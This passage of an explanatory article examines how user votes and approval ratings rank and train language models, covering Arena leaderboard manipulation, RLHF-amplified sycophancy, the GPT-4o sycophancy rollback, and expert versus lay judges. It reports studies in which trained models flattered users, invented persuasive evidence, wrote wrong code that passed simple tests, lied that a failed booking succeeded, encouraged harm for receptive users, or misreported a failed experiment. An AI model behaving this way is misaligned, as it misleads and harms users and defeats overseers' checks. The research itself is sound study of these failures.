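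Hidden versions make this worse, but by less than their number suggests, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions (Yang and Chen, 2026, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*). In their examples, 27 related versions gave a developer about as many chances at a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their test scores. In 391 of them, the ranking lacked statistical support even if no versions had been hidden.

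### Tuning a model to the voters

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score was for an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder (2025).

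In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters. Arena added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could see what voters had liked. When Arena later corrected for tone and emojis, the experimental model's score fell, which suggests that style accounted for some of its appeal.

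Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the episode later that month in Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. By then the released Maverick ranked 35th. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimizing too much for such benchmarks had led Meta astray, because they did not reflect what people wanted from its products. His account agrees with Arena's on the main point, that Meta made a version for the voters and released a different one, though he had an obvious reason to play down a ranking on which his model had done badly.

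*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes an experiment on how much Arena's data can help with such tuning. The team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, of which 0, 30 or 70 percent came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. MMLU is a general test of knowledge.

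| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve general knowledge. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is correct, and the team never measured the three models on the live site. However, the same training may also help there, because visitors often repeat one another's prompts. The team found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

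Arena has since written rules that would cover another case like Maverick's. A developer that wants a public score before a model's official launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. A developer can still tune the model it releases to please Arena's voters. The score would then accurately reflect what those voters like, but every customer would get a model tuned to the voters' preferences.

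### Careless and dishonest votes

Some Arena visitors may vote at random just to keep using the models for free. Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested the possible effect in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) by replacing a tenth of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracking three of the 64 ranked models. One rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed 21st. When a tenth of the votes deliberately favored one of these models instead, it climbed at least four places. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, so the experiment shows only what could happen if it were 10 percent.

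Far fewer votes can change which model ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In one set of Arena data, they needed to remove only two. Both were losses by the second-placed model, to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a loss to a much weaker opponent counts heavily against a competitor, so removing these two votes moved the second-placed model into first.

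| Data | Who judged | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Casual voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is sturdier than Arena's because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. The table shows that the expert judges account for only a little of the difference, since MT-Bench is also far sturdier than Arena when an AI judges both. The questions may explain part of the rest. Another likely reason is that MT-Bench compares only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps between them. The basketball ranking, which involves no voters, is almost as fragile as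 Arena's.

The models that changed places were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released a few months apart, so the two votes also did less damage than it might seem. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi found that reversing three well-chosen votes in the same data also changed first place. But when they required the new order to be clear after allowing for margins of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Random changes barely affected the overall order. A few votes can therefore decide a near tie, but they will not move a weak model into first place.

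Someone trying to cheat chooses votes deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose team included Arena's Angelopoulos and Chiang, estimated that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defenses. The team tested this on an offline copy of Arena. Another study, which Huang and colleagues summarize, put the number at a few hundred votes out of 1.7 million.

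Arena has added to its defenses several times, according to its changelog. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. One covers heavily repeated prompts and removes about 10 percent of votes. The other covers conversations in which people try to find out which model they are talking to, which account for less than 4 percent. In September it began discarding votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to old and new votes, and the rankings hardly changed.

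New ways of collecting votes can bring new distortions. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a correction for each bias before it started counting the votes in May.

Filtering out unusual voters is hardest, because a careless vote can look just like a sincere one. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but on most qualities they agreed only slightly more often than chance. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would have removed careful judges too.

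## What happens when a model is trained on user approval?

A small bias in votes does more damage in training than in a ranking. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, voters' slight preference for flattery hardly affected the order of the models. But when developers train a model on such votes, a bias that helps flattering answers win three more contests in a hundred can shape most of the model's answers.

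### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. If RLHF struck a perfect balance between raising the reward and staying close to the starting model, the chance of the model giving a particular answer would become:

new chance = old chance × e^(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β sets how hard training pushes for reward, and Z is a constant that makes the chances of all possible answers add up to 1.

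Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and people choose the flattering answer 53 percent of the time when all else is equal. A Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to add about 0.12 to the score of a flattering answer. With β at 1, the share of flattering answers rises only to 11 percent. With β at 10 it reaches 27 percent, and with β at 30 it reaches 80 percent, although the voters' tastes are the same throughout. (The values of β are invented.)

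Training strengthens a model's bad habit if answers that show the habit tend to earn higher rewards than other answers. The habit grows slowly if the model almost never shows it at the start, because training has few examples to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong belief to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

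The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. On prompts where agreeing with the user earned a higher reward, the chosen answer repeated the user's mistake more often as the number of candidates grew. On the other prompts, choosing this way made the answers more truthful. Optimizing for preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy where correcting the user earns a higher reward, though the one RLHF-trained model the team tested was more sycophantic overall than it was before RLHF.

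Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to prefer answers that match their mistaken beliefs. They did not test this, but if they are right, Arena votes and thumbs-up clicks in chat apps are a riskier source of rewards than the judgments of contractors like InstructGPT's.

Developers can overlook this kind of growth even in a released product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", but the habit also spread to answers without it. The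 reward didn't come from user votes, but a flattering tone could spread in the same way and be harder to notice.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Training can also amplify the reward model's mistakes. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that existing models wrote, so its scores become less reliable as training produces answers unlike the ones it learned from. The predicted reward then keeps rising while true quality levels off and eventually falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

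Meta tested a related risk on live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when Meta AI chatbot users would give a reply a heart ("Love") reaction. Users give one to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

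| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

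The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the team measured a drop in helpfulness using a separate reward model trained on annotators' preferences. A developer can catch a reward model's wrong predictions about what people like by showing them the new answers, but this test will not reveal the problem if people approve of worse answers. OpenAI faced this difficulty in April 2025.

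### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

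OpenAI did not measure how much the thumbs reward contributed. It is also unclear how new this use of feedback was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's accounts, said the company already used thumbs data to teach its models, and attributed the sycophancy to the update's focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, offline tests of abilities such as math, coding and chat generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to the training, so a good result could show that the training had worked but not that the signal was a good one to train on. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

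OpenAI also has in-house experts talk to each new model. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that users liked. It chose to launch, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

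OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an opt-in early testing phase for users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky" in comments collected in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

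Expert impressions were closer to the truth here than aggregate user approval. However, the experts were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, not physicians or lawyers checking answers in their own fields. OpenAI also did not report how often such hunches are false alarms, so it is unclear from one correct warning how much weight they deserve.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

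A model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two very simple tests, like the checks people ran in a pilot study.

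The team then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the reading answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of all answers approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
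|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose after RLHF. The reading model's answers contained more persuasive invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote. Judges spent at least as much time on the post-RLHF answers, so carelessness does not explain the results. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards were the cause.

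The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so these percentages do not describe current systems. The time limits also made errors easier to miss, though many casual voters probably spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

### Finding the users who reward bad behavior

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious harm. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

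In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence. The model learned to provide it, even when only 2 percent of users rewarded such replies. It used details about each user's character to identify those who would reward encouragement, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

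Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same. In Meta's later test with real users, Han and colleagues found cheerfulness and goodbyes but no comparable harm. However, they looked at average scores and read sample conversations, so they could easily have missed harm to a few users in every hundred.

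### How people rate flattering advice

Real people do rate sycophantic advice highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by comparing 11 leading models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

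The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either validated or criticized their behavior. The others imagined themselves in a dilemma and read either a validating or a critical reply. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to come back to it.

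People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic model felt 25 percent more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received validation. Making the replies warmer or more neutral did not significantly change these effects, so correcting votes for tone, as Arena does, would probably not be enough.

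Cheng and colleagues compared validating replies only with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. Even so, people gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to repair a relationship. The other person in the conflict, who might have wanted an apology, did not rate the advice.

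### Can other rewards contain the harm?

Approval data may be worth keeping because it carries information that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

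Ignoring users' attachment to a model can also provoke a backlash. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 13* that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within about a day. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. These users had been talking to versions released after the rollback, so they were not defending the April update.

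Developers can limit the harm by giving approval a small weight among other rewards. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw more hearts, a modest loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes. The margin of error for the gain in hearts ran from about 1 to 19 percent.

Williams and colleagues had less success with their safeguards. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the model still learned harmful behavior, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The examples improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have hidden the problem. The researchers also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. General safeguards can therefore miss the specific behavior that users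 are rewarding.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The method requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and they have not tested whether this minimal correction preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

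Anthropic has used approval data in testing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude behaved sycophantically in 9 percent of about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. It was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

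To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic invented relationship scenarios based on the situations that had prompted it. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

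Anthropic cautions that it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, since much else changed between the models. It also used Claude for the grading. The 9 percent figure is not comparable with the 51 percent that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because they chose posts in which other people had already judged the user to be wrong.

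## Do experts reach different verdicts from the crowd?

Casual voters sometimes approve of flattery and convincing wrong answers. This is a reason to hire experts only if they would judge the same answers differently. Experts often agree with casual voters on everyday questions, but the two groups disagree more on harder questions and in fields where training changes what a reader notices.

### Agreement on everyday questions

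Chiang and colleagues, the founders of Chatbot Arena, compared voters with experts early on. They took 160 contests that visitors had already voted on, each between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Experts who were not shown the models' names checked the facts with a search engine and then picked the better answer, spending three to five minutes on each contest. Voters agreed with the experts 73 to 83 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time.

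Early papers used "expert" loosely. Chiang and colleagues' experts were Berkeley graduate students, who were well educated and took their time but did not necessarily know the subject a visitor had asked about. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called its 58 judges experts because most were graduate students and more skilled than the average crowd worker.

The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose it 81 percent of the time and one expert chose it 89 percent of the time. If both had chosen independently and at random at those rates, they would have both picked GPT-4-Turbo in about 72 percent of contests (0.81 × 0.89) and both picked Llama in another 2 percent, for a total agreement rate of 74 percent. They actually agreed 73 percent of the time.

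| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

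The last column is calculated from the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published and ignores ties. Voters agreed with the expert 5 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict in three of the four comparisons, and slightly less often in the other. With so few contests, differences of several points could be luck. The safest reading is that voters and experts agreed on which model was better overall, which was easy to see, but agreed only modestly on which contests the weaker model won.

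Easy prompts raise agreement too. Anyone can see that a model has ignored a request for a short answer, and most people can tell whether a travel plan fits into three days. Visitors' prompts covered about 600 topics, from poetry to medical queries, and many needed no special knowledge to judge. Answers also took less reading to check than they do now, averaging 269 tokens in the founders' data, about a third of the 785 that Caoui found in votes from 2024 and 2025.

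Even with these lopsided pairs, the experts favored the stronger model more often than the voters did. They chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 87 and 89 percent of the time, compared with the voters' 81 percent, and over GPT-3.5-Turbo 83 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent. On Arena's rating scale, the experts' choices would make GPT-4-Turbo's lead roughly 65 to 165 points larger. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such mistakes help the weaker model, so they make two unequal models look closer than they are without changing their order.

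### What "PhD-level" means

AI companies often describe their models as having "PhD-level" knowledge. One influential source of that idea is *GPQA* (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published by Rein, Hou and colleagues. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in those fields wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them. The specialists got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterward. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

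In this sense, "PhD-level" describes a question that a specialist can usually answer but a clever outsider cannot, even with a search engine. A model that does well on such questions has a lot of knowledge and can reason about it. But each question is short and has one right answer, so a high score does not show that the model can plan an experiment or write a thesis.

By a rough calculation, an outsider's preference vote on such a question would be only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. Suppose an outsider either knows the answer or guesses. One who knew 12 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34 percent. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the same person would recognize the right one 12 percent of the time and pick it by luck in half of the remaining cases, for a total of 56 percent. By the same reasoning, a specialist would choose correctly 77 percent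 of the time. Real voters probably do worse than this outsider, since few spend half an hour on a vote. The wrong answer also comes with an argument in its favor, and Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make such arguments more persuasive.

According to the newsletter Every, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96 and 93 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions. If those questions are about as hard as GPQA's, the typical specialist now makes more mistakes on them than either model does. In that case, checking answers against a key is more reliable than asking experts or crowd voters to judge them, and experts are more useful for work that has no key.

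### Arena's expert ranking

Arena has tried to find expert judgments among the votes it already collects. In November 2025 it launched a separate ranking called Arena Expert, based on the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. Arena designed it to be harder than its older "hard" category, which covers about a third of all prompts. It also sorted prompts by occupation and added eight leaderboards, including ones for law and government, medicine and healthcare, and software.

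The new ranking, based on expert prompts, separated models that had scored about the same on general prompts. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 1, 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. Under the rating formula, Opus would be expected to win 49 percent of their contests. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, which raises Opus's expected win rate to about 65 percent. The scores already include style control, so simple differences in length or formatting are unlikely to explain the change.

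LMArena calls the difference between a model's expert and general scores its "expert advantage". Opus 4.5 had the largest of the 139 models, at +85, while Grok 4.1 had −25 and versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from −29 to −39. Reasoning models had a median of +15, and other models had a median of −9. But the version of Opus 4.5 that reasons first had +52, compared with +85 for the ordinary version.

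These results are hard to interpret because Arena classifies the prompt, not the person. A vote on a difficult exam question pasted in by a student can count as expert, while a cardiologist's vote on a dinner recipe probably won't. People who write demanding, specific prompts are likely to know more about the subject than the average visitor, but their questions are also harder, and either difference could change the ranking. For example, two good models may both write a decent recipe, but if only one can fix a difficult bug, a voter who runs the code will see which one, even without being an expert.

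Scale's earlier results suggest that harder questions explain at least part of the change. Scale had not chosen its Showdown users for their expertise in the subject of each prompt, yet they too consistently favored the reasoning versions of Claude only when the prompts were hard. Arena could separate the two explanations by showing a random group of visitors the answers to expert prompts. If these visitors produced the same ranking, the questions would explain the change.

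Scale has since used information about the voters themselves. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sorted Showdown users into 12 professional groups by the latest job title on their résumés. They found that knowing a voter's profession helped to predict the vote, even after they accounted for the topic of the prompt. Their measure of improvement was 305, compared with an average of about 209 expected if profession had no influence. The test shows that an effect exists but doesn't measure its size, and with about 108,000 contests even a small effect can be detected.

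In 32,535 contests about coding, software engineers rated all four models in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family much higher than people in other professions did. But engineers and other people ask different coding questions. Technology professionals wrote half of the questions about managing large clusters of software containers, but only 30 percent of all technology questions and 19 percent of those about building AI models. Of the questions professionals asked about their own field, 61 percent were highly difficult in medicine and 51 percent in law. Controlling for a broad topic such as "coding" or "health" therefore does not make the questions equally hard. Scale also sells expert feedback, so it benefits from the conclusion that profession matters.

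Gu and colleagues give a simpler reason to be cautious about occupational rankings. Healthcare professionals wrote only 11 percent of the health questions on Scale's application, and legal professionals wrote about 4 percent of the legal ones. The professionals asked about surgery, psychiatric treatment and court filings, while other users asked about exercise, skin conditions and visas. A medical leaderboard that counts every vote equally may therefore be a reasonable guide for patients but a poor one for doctors.

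### Giving both groups the same text

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of expertise is to have experts and non-experts judge the same work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this for literary writing. They asked 28 writers, mostly from leading graduate programs in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT, training it further on the author's complete works.

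The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared passages in pairs, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. No writer judged their own passage.

| AI passage | Question | Trained writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions alone | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
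| From instructions alone | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| After fine-tuning | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| After fine-tuning | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for passages written from instructions alone are calculated from the published odds ratios.)

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the ordinary AI passages. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general readers' 57 percent is therefore a slight lean within a group whose tastes varied widely.

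The verdicts differ partly because trained writers notice and dislike certain habits of style. AI-detection software identified 97 percent of the ordinary AI passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly the software identified a passage as AI, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. General readers were much less sensitive to this. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, especially clichés, account for only 16 percent of the effect on trained writers. Once fine-tuning had removed the familiar habits, trained writers chose the AI passages more often than those written by their peers.

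Experts and lay readers also give different reasons for their choices. In a related experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 expert and 131 lay judges to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. The experts preferred human writing in 83 percent of cases when the models were given only instructions, but preferred AI writing in 62 percent after the models were fine-tuned. In interviews afterward, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

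Neither group made a factual mistake. A publisher of literary fiction might trust the trained writers, and a company whose customers want clear, pleasant prose might trust the general readers. In training, a developer who rewarded the general readers' choices in the first comparison would probably have pushed the models further toward prose the trained writers disliked. The models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

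### When a wrong answer looks right

In medicine, when lay people disagree with experts, the lay people may be wrong. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 health questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical platform, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each AI answer was accurate. Based on the physicians' doubts, the researchers labeled 44 percent of the AI answers as low in accuracy.

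The researchers then showed a selection of the answers to 300 members of the public in three experiments. In the first, people judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, about the same as guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. When people rated answers without knowing the source, they found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They also said they were likely to follow the advice in them, including potentially harmful advice.

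One person on HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI answer was that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". That answer is cautious and easy to read, and a reader who did not already know how doctors treat the condition would see no sign of a mistake.

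Style control would probably not have helped, because the three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty. Each kind averaged between 40 and 47 words. However, people rated their understanding of the AI answers slightly higher, at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for the doctors' replies. Some of the doctors' replies contained typos and clipped phrases, which may have counted against them.

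Accuracy may have had some influence on the lay people in Shekar and colleagues' study, who rated accurate AI answers above the doctors' replies and inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' replies. Presentation also affected the physicians, who rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. The model is now old, and its 44 percent is no guide to how often current models make medical errors. The study is more useful as evidence of what lay readers miss when an error is present.

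### Experts grading finished work

The comparisons so far involve passages and answers that take a few minutes to read. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on longer tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against rubrics based on what Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

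Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the employee standard either. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

This comparison sets experts' grades against an index of benchmark scores, not against casual voters' preferences. It shows that a model can lead the index and still produce work that specialists would not accept from a colleague. All the tasks come from one workplace, so an employer with other tasks or a lower standard might be more satisfied. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult but makes the average a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can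 already do.

Hong and colleagues describe two failures, one of which would probably have been easier for an outsider to spot. Fable 5.1 designed a graphic too crowded with information to communicate well, while a human designer produced a simple chart. Many casual voters would probably have preferred the designer's version if they had seen the two side by side. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the written conclusion could easily have believed it. To catch the mistake, someone had to look at how the experiment had run and know that an empty answer can mean a faulty setup.

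Experts are most likely to correct a verdict when the fault lies in something the answer does not show, as with the failed experiment and the emphysema question. General readers may miss such a fault even with more time, as GPQA's outsiders did after half an hour of searching. On the literary passages, the trained writers reached a different verdict because they had a different standard, and more fact-checking would not have brought the general readers closer to it. In that case, a developer first has to decide whose taste the model should serve.

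## How is expert judgment turned into a score or a reward?

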